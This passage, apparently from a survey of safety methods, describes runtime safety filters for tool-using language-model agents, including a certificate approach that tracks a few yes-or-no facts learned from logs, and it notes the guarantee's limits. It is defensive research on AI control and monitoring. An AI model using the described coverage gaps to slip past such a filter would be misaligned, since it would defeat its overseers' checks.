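Later work has begun to apply these ideas to language-model agents. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) takes a control-theoretic approach to guardrails for generative AI, aiming for recovery rather than refusal. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) replaces the rich internal state with a few yes-or-no facts about an agent's situation, such as whether it has opened an untrusted file. Engineers choose the facts, which define a finite set of states. Ten facts would give 1,024 states, few enough to solve the problem in a table. The filter learns from logs how tool calls change the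 facts, and limits the probability of an unsafe outcome within a task of bounded length.

A table and a bounded task make a value network and a discount unnecessary. One certificate also covers every agent that respects the filter. The experiments used a filter built from the logs of a scripted agent and tested it with that agent and three openly available language models. The guarantee is a limit on probability, which is weaker than the worst-case safety the original game requires. It covers only dangers that the chosen facts can express.
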